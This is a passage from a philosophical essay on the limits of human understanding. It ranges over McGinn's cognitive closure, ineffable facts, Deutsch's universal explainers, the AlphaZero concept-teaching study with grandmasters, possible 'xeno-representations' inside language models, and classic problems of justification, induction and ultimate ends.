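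McGinn also compares people today with the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Ice Age Europe, and thinks it would have been absurd to claim that everything was knowable by their intellect. But Cro-Magnon brains were much the same as ours. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might reasonably conclude that creatures used to slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. The visitors would have been wrong, because humans came to understand both without better brains.

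### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry's main objection is that McGinn uses "understand" in two senses. One is representational access, the ability to produce an accurate theory of something. The other is imaginative grasp, which means finding a theory intuitively intelligible. McGinn concludes that people cannot have the true theory of consciousness, but much of his evidence is about how bewildering the subject feels, as when he writes that "the head spins in theoretical disarray".

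They distinguish four situations that people could be in:

| Can people produce the true theory? | What do they find intelligible? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | Why ice floats |
| Yes | Not the true theory | Quantum mechanics, if it is true |
| No | A false theory | Materialist theories of consciousness, according to McGinn |
| No | Not the true theory, even if someone handed it to them | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

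According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn overlooks the possibility that people will find the true theory of consciousness but never get used to it. Something similar seems to have happened with quantum mechanics. Suppose a photon, a particle of light, can reach a detector by two routes. When only one route is open, a quarter of the photons arrive, whichever route it is. Quantum mechanics assigns each route a number called an amplitude, whose square is the probability, and in a suitable apparatus the amplitudes are ½ and −½. When both routes are open, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring. The sum is zero, so opening the second route stops any photons from reaching the detector. The arithmetic is easy, but it is very hard to picture what the photon is doing.

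This example has a weakness, however, because physicists agree about the predictions but disagree about which interpretation is right. They may have an excellent method for predicting what their instruments will show but not an accurate theory of the quantum world. A follower of McGinn could say that the most people can hope for with consciousness is a similar method, which would predict everyone's experiences from their brain states without explaining them. Du Bois-Reymond already allowed for that.

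A better example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, which Boudry and colleagues also discuss. A tesseract consists of two cubes with their matching corners joined, just as a cube consists of two squares joined that way. It therefore has 16 corners, 8 from each cube, and 32 edges, 12 from each cube plus the 8 that join them. Mathematicians can work out its symmetries and its three-dimensional shadow in the same way. Most people cannot picture a tesseract as they can a cube, but the mathematical description is complete.

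The charge of equivocation is only partly fair to McGinn. His third premise does depend on what would remove a feeling of mystery, but his fourth concerns the theory itself, because it is about which concepts people can form. McGinn had also considered whether people might already have the right explanation and still be baffled, because they know experiences by introspection and brains by perception. He answered that if God gave people P, they would surely stop being baffled, but quantum mechanics makes that much less certain.

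People's imaginative grasp of an idea can also improve. Robert McCauley, whom Boudry and colleagues quote, observes that people once found it just as hard to believe that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Physics students at first have to trust the mathematics of quantum mechanics, but experts can often sense that a result is wrong before they find the error.

### Tools, notation and metaphor

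Boudry and colleagues also apply their point about tools to closure, arguing that tools for thinking work the way a bat detector does. Nobody can hear the calls that most bats use to navigate, but a cheap electronic detector lowers their pitch until people can.

They count metaphors among these tools. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, with electrons in place of planets. The solar system had once been hard to understand too, and Isaac Newton had explained orbits by comparing planets to a ball fired from a cannon on a very high mountain. If the cannon fires the ball fast enough, the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls, so it never lands. Rutherford's comparison turned out to be wrong in important respects, but it helped physicists reach a better theory.

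Boudry and his co-authors want anyone who claims closure to rule out every possible combination of such tools. McGinn does not try to do this, and he even allows that people might reach the truths of philosophy with "intellectual prostheses" or enhanced brains.

McGinn's best reply would be that tools may only rearrange concepts people already have. A microscope shows smaller things in space, and a metaphor explains something new by comparing it to something familiar. If the theory of consciousness needs a concept unlike any that people have, more microscopes and metaphors won't supply it. McGinn makes a similar point about neuroscience when he says that the small processes researchers have found in the brain seem no closer to consciousness than the brain's colour or shape.

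But people can form very different concepts by rearranging old ones. For centuries mathematicians thought that no number could have a square of −1, because the square of any positive or negative number is positive. In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton defined complex numbers as pairs of ordinary numbers, with the rule that (a, b) times (c, d) is (ac − bd, ad + bc). By this rule (0, 1) times itself is (−1, 0), which represents −1. Hamilton needed only ordinary arithmetic and the idea of a pair, and quantum mechanics now uses complex numbers constantly. So the reply works only if P requires a concept that nobody could define in terms of existing ones. McGinn's fourth premise was supposed to establish this, but it does not.

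No definition can give a person born blind the experience of seeing red, but she can still learn the physics and neuroscience of colour vision.

### What evolution suggests

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 1997 that natural selection gives no reason to expect the human mind to grasp every truth. Evolution solves immediate problems with few resources, and human ancestors did not need to understand consciousness to have children. Pinker was sympathetic to McGinn's conjecture and suggested that the traditional problems of philosophy do not suit a mind that works by combining parts.

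Nicholas Rescher drew the opposite conclusion, that if evolution has produced intelligent creatures, their world must be intelligible. Boudry and Vlerick have made the related argument that the brain, which uses about a fifth of a resting person's energy, would not have evolved to use so much if it did not help people understand their surroundings.

Neither argument supports a strong conclusion about consciousness. Natural selection can favor a large brain if it helps its owner find food, avoid poisonous plants and work out who is lying. That requires a world with some regularities on a human scale, but the fundamental laws of that world could still be incomprehensible. The pessimistic argument gives equally little reason to expect people to understand quantum mechanics, which their ancestors never needed, yet people discovered it. McGinn finds it astonishing that an organ that evolved for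 practical purposes can do physics. He thinks physics was possible because people could extend their everyday awareness of objects in space, and that nothing similar leads from everyday thinking to a theory of consciousness. This repeats the fourth premise of his 1989 argument, so evolution does not provide separate support for it.

McGinn also suggests that evolution may already have solved the mind–body problem. Genes contain instructions for building conscious creatures, so he thinks they probably represent the principles by which brains produce consciousness, in a code that human reason cannot translate. But instructions for making something need not include a theory of how it works. People baked bread for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive.

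Charles Darwin raised a more general worry in an 1881 letter, which Vlerick and Boudry quote. He wondered why anyone should trust the human mind's convictions if it developed from the minds of lower animals, since nobody would trust a monkey's convictions. This doubt undermines itself if taken that far, because the theory of evolution is also the work of a human mind.

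## Whether there could be thoughts that no human can express or learn

McGinn thinks people can ask how brains produce consciousness but cannot form the concepts needed to answer. There might also be facts so unlike anything people can think about that nobody could even ask about them. Philosophers call such facts *ineffable* for human beings, meaning that no language or concepts humans could acquire would express them.

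An ineffable idea would be one that people could not learn with any amount of time, teaching and equipment. Many ideas that sound ineffable are only unfamiliar or hard to learn. If an idea is unfamiliar, nobody has happened to think of it, but a specialist might understand it within minutes of hearing it. If it is hard to learn, it may take years of training, or more years than anyone lives. General relativity was unfamiliar to everyone in 1900 and is still hard to learn, but thousands of people understand it.

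### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality probably has aspects that people cannot conceive of. He points out that some human beings are already in this position compared with others. Someone whose mind stays at the level of a nine-year-old's can talk, count and make friends, but according to Nagel she will never understand Gödel's theorem or Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. The argument then goes roughly like this:

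1. There could be a species whose members all had minds like hers.
2. They could live in a world where nobody was any cleverer.
3. Magnets would still obey Maxwell's equations there, so that world would contain facts that nobody in it could conceive of.
4. There could also be beings who stood to us as we stand to the nine-year-olds, and who understood facts that we cannot conceive of.
5. Those facts would not disappear if the higher beings did. So there could be facts that no human can conceive of, whether or not anyone else can.

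Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. A philosopher among them suspects that there are things minds like theirs could never understand. He would be right, so a colleague who told him the idea made no sense would be wrong.

This is a good argument that ineffable facts are possible. Nagel argues that they are also probable, because human minds are a small and accidental part of the world and it would be surprising if they could grasp everything real. That is reasonable, but it doesn't identify any particular fact that people are missing.

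It is also unclear what stops the nine-year-olds. If they lose track of long chains of reasoning, then notes, better teaching or a few hundred years of practice (which nobody lives long enough to test) might get them to Maxwell's equations, and their limit would be bounded.

### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asks what would justify calling some creatures' noises a language if nobody could translate any of them. Davidson held that we could not justify it by saying that most of the noises are true statements about the world, because we do not understand truth apart from translation. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and stating this condition in English translates the sentence.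 If he is right, "mostly true but untranslatable" has no clear meaning, and we would have no reason to think that the noises expressed thoughts.

Davidson gave a different argument about languages that people could partly translate. An interpreter has to assume that the speakers are mostly right about what is going on around them, because otherwise she could not begin to translate what they say. If some of their sentences still seem strange in translation, she can attribute this to either unusual concepts or unusual beliefs, and nothing can settle which is correct.

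Neither argument weakens Nagel's case much. The nine-year-olds' language translates easily into part of ours, although much of ours does not translate into theirs. Higher beings could likewise have words for rain and the number three, as we do, and also discuss things for which we have no words. If an interpreter cannot translate a sentence at all, she does not face the choice between attributing strange beliefs to the speaker and attributing strange concepts.

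Other creatures could also give us evidence that they have thoughts, even if we couldn't translate them. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, observes that human science has changed the Earth in ways obvious to other species, none of which can understand the science. Suppose that visitors from another planet exchanged a long signal before building each new machine, and that the machine failed whenever the signal was garbled. We would have excellent reason to believe that the signal contained information about the machine, even if every attempt to translate it failed.

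### Hofweber on ineffable facts

The philosopher Thomas Hofweber thinks that whether there are ineffable facts depends on what people are doing when they talk about facts. "The fact that snow is white" might name something that exists independently of language, as "Oslo" names a city. Hofweber grants that, if so, some facts are probably ineffable, since it would be quite a coincidence if humans could express all of them.

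But he argues that such phrases are not names. For example, "Ben fears that it will rain" means something different from "Ben fears the proposition that it will rain". If "that it will rain" were a name for a proposition, the two sentences should mean the same.

On Hofweber's view, talk of facts in general is a way of summing up sentences in our own language. If Anna says "Ben knows something that I don't", this is true because something more specific is true, such as "Ben knows that the shop is shut, and Anna doesn't". Similarly, "there is a fact that no human can express" amounts to an endless list of alternatives: "no human can express the fact that snow is white, or no human can express the fact that grass is green, or …". Each alternative is false because it expresses the fact it mentions, so Hofweber concludes that there are no ineffable facts.

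Hofweber counts a thought as expressible even if people lack the words for it, as long as they could express it with the help of something present. An ancient Greek had no words to say that wine tastes better than Diet Pepsi, but with a can of it in front of him he could have said that wine tastes better than *this*.

Hofweber's analysis of language may be correct, but it seems to answer a different question from Nagel's. The nine-year-olds could use the same reasoning to conclude that no fact is ineffable for them. Hofweber could say that this conclusion is true in their language, although we can truly say in ours that there is a great deal they cannot express. Higher beings might then truly say in their language that there is a great deal we cannot express.

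We can also ask Nagel's question without mentioning facts. Could some creature understand a sentence that no human could ever learn to understand? Hofweber's list of alternatives doesn't settle this question, because we can talk about a sentence, or about the creature that uses it, without understanding the sentence ourselves.

### The counting argument

Some people argue for ineffable properties by counting. Every description is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so one could list all the descriptions of sets of whole numbers, shortest first. Let D be the set of every number n that does not belong to the nth set on the list. As in Turing's diagonal argument, D is not on the list, because for every n, either D or the nth set contains n, but not both. Each set of numbers has a corresponding property, that of belonging to the set, so there are more properties than descriptions.

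But the sentence that introduced D described it. This is not a contradiction, because the description of D mentions what other descriptions mean, and no precise language can define this for all its own descriptions. So D has no description in the original language but has one in a richer language. The argument shows that every precise language leaves something out, but we can also use it to describe an example of what is missing.

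There are still too many sets for people ever to describe them all. Most of these sets have no pattern. If someone tossed a coin forever and wrote down the number of every toss that came up heads, the record would almost certainly have no shorter description. Nobody needs a concept for such a set, so a property can lack a name without mattering.

In *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues apply the counting argument to large language models. At each point in its calculation, a model has an internal state made up of thousands of numbers, and any set of possible states counts as a property. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of states, N, is finite and there are 2ᴺ properties. One could describe any property by listing every state and marking each as in or out. But if a state consisted of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the list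 would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ entries, a number with 19,729 digits.

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these properties are arbitrary and play no part in what the model does. The counting argument therefore shows little. If a model uses a distinction, its program computes that distinction, and the program is a finite description that fits on a few hard drives. The description may be much too long for anyone to understand, but establishing that would require studying the model.

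### Wolpert on language and mathematics

Wolpert also suspects that human language and mathematics are severely limited. People write mathematics in finite strings of symbols, and he asks whether a complete account of physical reality must take that form or whether it is merely the form human brains can handle.

Being limited to finite strings is probably not specific to humans. As far as physicists know, a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. If so, any creature that sends a message in a finite time chooses from a finite number of distinguishable messages, and people could in principle record its choice as a string of zeros and ones, though they might not understand the message.

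Like Pinker, Wolpert argues from evolution. Because brains use so much energy, he thinks, natural selection should have given our ancestors little more intelligence than they needed to survive. If a complete science requires some mental ability that was useless to them and that does not arise as a side effect of a useful one, we should expect people to lack it. But that condition is most of what the argument needs to prove, and Wolpert admits that people discovered particle physics, which would not have helped our ancestors survive.

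He adds a statistical argument. Billions of species have lived on Earth, and every one except ours was unable to understand some feature of the world, since none could follow human science. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all n cases so far have had some property, the chance that the next one lacks it is 1/(n + 2). With a billion species, the chance that human beings are the exception is about one in a billion.

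Wolpert calls this argument crude, and it would also lead to false conclusions. No other species can do calculus, so the same rule gives odds of about a billion to one that humans can't either. The rule works only if we have no reason to think the next case differs from the earlier ones, and we have plenty of reason to think humans differ from other species.

Wolpert also describes how tools for thinking and technology improve each other, so that human abilities have grown very fast without much genetic change. This weakens his evolutionary argument, because the abilities natural selection gave our ancestors are then a poor guide to what people can learn with writing, mathematics and computers.

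### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defends the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks that people can understand anything that anyone can understand. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process as closely as one likes, given enough time and memory. This includes everything that goes on in any brain or other thinking thing.
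2. People can carry out any program that a universal computer can, since they can follow its instructions with pencil and paper.
3. Understanding is a kind of computation, so people could understand whatever another mind understands.
4. Minds can therefore differ only in knowledge, speed and memory, and people can make up for a shortage of these by learning and by building machines.
5. So whatever anyone can explain, someone could explain to people, given enough time and memory.

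Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". He says that if other beings could understand something that people could not, even with the help of machines, the world would not really be explicable. He regards that idea as an appeal to the supernatural.

The first step is widely accepted, and it fails only if physics permits some process that no Turing machine could simulate. The third step is much more doubtful. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for answering Chinese questions. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word. Many philosophers reply that the man and rulebook together understand Chinese, but even if they are right, the man himself has not learned any.

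Nagel's nine-year-olds could follow rules such as "if you see a 1, rub it out, write 0 and move left", which are enough for universal computation. With enough paper, they could simulate Einstein's brain while he thought about relativity. A common but very rough estimate is that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at one operation a second they would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of his thinking. The children would not understand relativity by doing this, even if the simulated Einstein did. So either Nagel was wrong to think that they could never learn it, or being able to compute everything does not guarantee being able to understand everything.

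Deutsch could answer that a universal explainer must be able to create new explanations as well as follow rules, and that anyone who can do this can learn the rest in time. But then the universality of computers no longer supports his conclusion, and the support has to come from the history of science. That history shows how far human explanations have reached, but it cannot include a case in which people failed to learn something that another mind understood.

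Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, also questions the second step. He notes that many people equate human beings with universal computers, but some computer scientists describe what a person can compute in practice as much more restricted. This restriction matters less for someone with a pencil or a laptop than for an unaided brain.

Yampolskiy argues that people could never understand some decisions of a highly intelligent AI. One of his reasons is that a human mind has only finitely many states, so it cannot fully understand a mind that has many more. But understanding something does not require a separate mental state for each of its states. A one-gigabyte memory chip has about 2^8,600,000,000 possible states, and engineers understand it because they understand one memory cell and how the cells are connected.

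He also thinks some concepts would require an IQ above 250, which nobody has ever had. An IQ score compares a person with other people. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, which only about one person in 10²³ would reach. We can't infer from that rarity which concepts such a person could grasp.

A better argument is that an accurate explanation may be too long to be useful. Yampolskiy describes an AI system that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. Explaining the decision by the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted, but listing all hundred with their weights would not be much use. Yampolskiy accepts only completely accurate explanations, which would rule out most of the explanations doctors and historians give. Still, no method can shorten every possible description without losing information,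 so some accurate explanations might be enormously long.

If the shortest explanation of something ran to a trillion words, one person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23,000 years to finish it. Deutsch's conclusion allows for this with the condition "given enough time and memory", but nobody has that much time. An essay in Nautilus suggests that learning what a more advanced civilisation knew might happen in stages and take generations. A thousand people could divide up the trillion words and finish in about 23 years, but none of them would have read the whole explanation. The time needed in these cases is finite, so Deutsch could be right that no explanation is impossible for people to learn, and there could still be many that no one ever learns.

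### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a small test of whether people can learn the ideas of a much stronger thinker. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could nonetheless recover many human chess concepts from its neural network. Although people and AlphaZero learn very differently, they arrived at some of the same ideas, presumably because they were playing the same game.

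Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have. They took positions where two late versions of the program chose different moves. In each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones from its search, and calculated the simplest pattern in the network's activity that was stronger in the chosen continuation. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.

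They then tried to teach the concepts to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. A concept counted as teachable if training on examples helped the earlier version find the right move in new positions. Finally, they kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

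Four top grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's solutions, without naming or describing the concepts, and gave them new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
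|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

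The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is thin. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as a single observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, though the gain is still more than twice that. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the lesson may partly have taught the players to look for strange moves in general.

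We also can't tell from the study what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the researchers had selected concepts that another program could learn. They discarded 97.6% of the candidates when they chose the earlier version of AlphaZero to teach. Those concepts weren't necessarily unteachable, since a concept could also be dropped because the earlier version already played that way. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report of the study, describes a concept that one grandmaster failed to learn, but the players had limited time, so the concept may just have been hard.

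The study does show that a good player can learn an idea from a few examples even if it has been missing from centuries of human chess. The players also learned something that nobody could clearly put into words. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious exactly what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

An idea may be describable even when experts cannot put it into words. People who sort day-old chicks by sex have traditionally learned by practice and found it hard to explain what they see. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar wrote a short set of instructions based on an expert's knowledge, and beginners who read them sorted photographs of chicks about as well as professionals.

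### Ideas that scientists are unlikely to have

In chess, people can usually check whether an unfamiliar move is good by playing on. Researchers have started to look for unfamiliar ideas in science too, but these take longer to check. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding research ideas that make sense but that scientists are unlikely to propose. The team broke 16,068 papers about language models down into 273 recurring ideas, which they call "idea atoms". There are 3,353,896 ways to choose three of these. A researcher who spent a minute on each combination, eight hours a day, would need about 19 years to consider them all.

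They trained one model to estimate how well the ideas in a combination fit together, and another to estimate whether any group of existing authors was likely to think of it. Then they looked for combinations that scored high on the first measure and low on the second. To test the method, they built it using only papers published before 2025 and checked whether it picked out combinations that appeared in 2025 papers. When it selected less than 1% of the possible combinations, it found these 35.9 times as often as chance would. When they gave more weight to how unlikely authors were to think of a combination, it found strictly new ones at 3.24 times the chance rate.

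These ideas are "alien" only in the sense of being unfamiliar. Each of the 273 components has a description in ordinary English, so any combination of three can be expressed too. The test also counts a combination as a success only if human researchers published it, so it provides no evidence about ideas that people would never have had. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) makes the same distinction, calling an AI system that produces unfamiliar but understandable hypotheses a "cultural alien". A "cognitive" alien would make predictions that no human scientist could understand.

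### Distinctions inside language models

Pierucci and colleagues want to look for something closer to a cognitive alien. They suggest that language models may use internal distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, and call these *xeno-representations*. In one imagined example, the same pattern of activity occurs in response to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids the expected final chord, an exception to a legal rule, and a late step that changes a program's result. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

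They separate identifying a distinction from interpreting it. Researchers can identify a pattern if they can find it repeatedly and strengthening or suppressing it changes the model's output predictably. They might do this without knowing what the pattern means. A good candidate for a xeno-representation would be a pattern that stayed stable and had clear effects while every attempt to describe its meaning failed or gave inconsistent results.

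Pierucci and colleagues also argue that nearly everything researchers have found inside language models looks familiar because researchers usually start with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for a matching pattern. This is a fair criticism of the evidence that human and machine concepts overlap, but it is not evidence that the models contain any other concepts. The models learned mostly from human writing, so one would expect them to share many human concepts.

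People might also fail to describe a pattern because it is a jumble of several ordinary concepts, or a by-product of the method used to find it. Pierucci and colleagues also sometimes move from saying that people have no concept for a distinction to saying that it is unavailable to human cognition. But people can acquire concepts they lack, as they did with the gene.

To tell these apart, researchers could borrow the method of the AlphaZero study. They could show people hundreds of texts, labeled by whether they produce the pattern, and test whether people can sort new ones. People who learned to do this would have acquired the concept, or something close to it, even if they could not define it. If they failed after months of practice while a differently built AI system learned the same distinction from the same examples, the distinction would at least be hard for people to learn. This would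 not establish that learning it was impossible, because more practice, better examples or a better notation might still help.

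## Domains said to lie outside reason: first principles, ultimate ends and practical judgement

A child can ask why the world exists, what is worth wanting, or how anyone knows that the Sun will rise tomorrow. These questions and most of their proposed answers use ordinary words, so people who place the questions outside reason can't claim that we lack the concepts to understand them. They usually say that arguments end before reaching an answer, or that evidence could not support this kind of answer.

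### Agrippa's trilemma

Someone who believes that a train leaves at 9.14 can cite the timetable. If asked why she trusts the timetable, she can say that it was right last week, and if asked how she knows that, she can appeal to her memory. The Pyrrhonians, a school of ancient sceptics, thought that this could go only three ways. She gives new reasons forever, she repeats a reason she has already given, or she stops without one. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, after one of the sceptics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns it into an argument, which goes roughly like this:

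1. A justified belief either is *basic*, meaning that its justification does not come from other beliefs, or gets its justification from a chain of other beliefs.
2. No justified belief is basic.
3. Every chain of beliefs goes on forever, goes round in a circle or contains an unjustified belief.
4. No chain of any of these kinds can justify a belief.
5. There are therefore no justified beliefs.

The argument would apply to any reasoner and every subject, so it is a poor way to show that one particular domain lies outside reason. If a theologian can use it to avoid giving reasons, so can an astrologer, and it undermines beliefs about train times as much as beliefs about God. Anyone who accepts its conclusion also has no justification for believing its premises. In *The Limits of Reason*, Joseph Wayne Smith makes a broad case that reason fails at its foundations. He admits that his position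 is "self-undermining", but takes this as further evidence against reason. It could just as well be evidence that one of his premises is false.

*Foundationalists* reject step 2 of the trilemma. They think that seeing a tomato in good light can justify the belief that there is a tomato there, and that the experience needs no justification because it is not itself a belief. The sceptic will ask why such experiences should justify such beliefs. *Externalists* answer that they do if the experiences are reliably connected with the truth, whether or not the person knows that they are.

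This answer can make knowledge suspiciously easy to get. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver who trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Whenever the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts this as a success for the gauge. After many such successes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If it is, all her beliefs came from reliable processes, so externalism seems to imply that she now knows it is reliable. But her method would have recorded the same successes with a broken gauge. An externalist could avoid this by requiring a test that the gauge might have failed, such as checking the tank with a dipstick.

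*Coherentists* think that beliefs support one another like the answers in a crossword, rather than in a chain, and that the whole set is justified or not. The usual objection is that if a reader and a swimmer swapped all their beliefs, each set would fit together as well as before, but the reader would believe that she was swimming. Many philosophers therefore combine coherence with some role for experience, just as the answers in a crossword have to fit the clues as well as each other.

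Another response, which draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, is that inquiry starts from beliefs that are neither justified nor unjustified. One of his examples was that nobody had been to the Moon, which people could take for granted around 1950, when he was writing. They had to give up that belief in 1969, so taking a belief for granted doesn't put it beyond the reach of inquiry. People can examine any of their starting points by relying on other ones, but they can't defend all their beliefs at once without relying on any of them.

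### Induction and deduction

Hume's problem of induction, discussed earlier with the no-free-lunch theorems, is a similar difficulty about predictions. Using past experience to show that the future will resemble the past is circular. Hume thought that a proof like those in mathematics could not show it either, because there is no contradiction in the Sun's failing to rise tomorrow. He thought that people make such predictions out of habit, not because of an argument.

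The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* covers several replies to the problem. Max Black defended the self-supporting argument that induction has worked so far and so will probably keep working. But a gambler who always expects the opposite of what has happened before could say that his method has always failed and so will probably work next time. Each method supports itself, so self-support can't show which to use. Peter Strawson thought the problem rested on a misunderstanding, because relying on experience is part of what "reasonable" means. On his view, asking whether it is reasonable is like asking whether the law is legal. He may be right about the word, but that doesn't assure us that reasonable people's predictions will be correct.

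Hans Reichenbach made a more modest claim, that if any method of prediction works in the long run, induction will too. If a fortune-teller kept being right, for example, her record would be a regularity, and people who rely on induction would start to consult her. This gives people a reason to use induction even though it doesn't show that any method will work.

Deduction has no guarantee of its own either. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an 1895 dialogue, has the Tortoise give Achilles a short argument about a triangle:

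- **A:** If two lengths both equal a third length, they equal one another.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle both equal a certain third length.
- **Z:** Those two sides are equally long.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept C as well: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise agrees, but it still does not accept Z and has Achilles add D, "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." Some months later they have reached 1,001 steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

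Achilles goes wrong as soon as he asks the Tortoise to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The argument already has enough premises if Z follows from A and B, and if it doesn't follow, the Tortoise should not accept C. The Tortoise lacks the readiness to draw a conclusion, which no extra premise will supply. A pocket calculator likewise adds because of how its circuits work, without having accepted a statement about adding.

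Nobody can use an argument to persuade a creature that draws no inferences to start drawing them, and any argument for a rule of logic will itself follow some rule. This limits persuasion and justification, but it doesn't put any truth about triangles out of reach, since anyone who does draw inferences can get from the premises to the conclusion.

### Kant on the beginning of the world

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that when people reason about the world as a whole, they can prove contradictory answers to the same question. He called such a pair of proofs an antinomy. One of his antinomies concerns whether the world had a beginning in time.

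- **It had a beginning.** Suppose it did not. Then an infinite series of events has already happened. But nobody can complete an infinite series by going through it one member at a time, so the series could never have reached today.
- **It had no beginning.** Suppose it did. Then there was an empty time before it. But every moment of empty time is like every other, so there was nothing to make the world begin at one moment and not another. It could not have begun at all.

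Kant blamed both proofs' assumption that the world is a complete whole whose age is either finite or infinite, regardless of what anyone can experience. He thought time was the form in which human beings experience things. People can always look for an earlier event, but they never experience the whole series, so he concluded that the world as a whole has neither a finite nor an infinite age.

Neither of these proofs is sound. If both were, their contradictory conclusions would be excellent evidence that reason breaks down somewhere. The first proof assumes a start on an infinitely distant first day, but an infinite past has no first day, and each of its days is only a finite number of days ago. Similarly, the series …, −3, −2, −1 has an end but no beginning. The second proof assumes that time existed before the world did. Augustine had suggested more than a thousand years earlier that time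 began with the world, and Einstein's theory of gravity allows for this. Physicists have models with and without a beginning, and they don't know whether the Big Bang, about 13.8 billion years ago, was the beginning of everything. They may never find out, but only because the evidence may be lost.

Kant's warning was still useful. Each proof tries to settle the age of the world without examining it, and neither succeeds.

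### Facts with no explanation

If physicists explained the Big Bang, someone could ask what explained their explanation. Gottfried Leibniz held that every fact has a sufficient reason, so a complete explanation always exists. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued against this. Let W be the combination of all the truths that could have been otherwise. If whatever explains W could have been otherwise, it is part of W and would have to help explain itself. If it could not have been otherwise, and it guarantees W, then W could not have been otherwise either. So either everything had to be as it is, or W has no complete explanation.

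A defender of Leibniz might say that an explanation need not guarantee what it explains. Smoking can explain a man's lung cancer, although many smokers never get it. But this may leave unexplained why he got cancer and another man just like him did not.

Philosophers call a fact with no explanation *brute*. If there are brute facts, no reasoner can explain them, but only because there is no explanation to find. McGinn, by contrast, thinks consciousness has an explanation that people cannot grasp.

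It is hard to tell whether a fact is brute. In 1596 Johannes Kepler thought there were exactly six planets because the five regular solids fit neatly between six spheres. There turned out to be more planets, and their number now looks like an accident of how the solar system formed. But for over two centuries it seemed a coincidence that the mass that makes an object hard to push is the same as the mass that makes it heavy, until Einstein built a theory of gravity around this equality. A long failure to find an explanation is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

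### Hume on what to want

Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says that he wants to stay healthy, because illness is painful. If someone asks why he dislikes pain, he has no further reason to give and does not need one. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". His argument is roughly this:

1. Reason discovers what is true or false.
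2. A belief alone never moves anyone to act. Knowing where the tap is will send someone to it only if she wants water.
3. A basic desire is neither true nor false, because it does not describe anything.
4. So reason can correct a desire only by correcting a belief behind it, as when a thirsty person learns that her glass contains petrol.

Hume accepted that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger need not be making a mistake in reasoning.

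One reply is that reason can also show that a person's desires are inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 10p each time to swap a drink for one he likes better. If he starts with tea, he will swap it for juice, then coffee, then tea again, and end up 30p poorer. But a consistent person can still have terrible aims, so we cannot work out which ends to choose from consistency alone.

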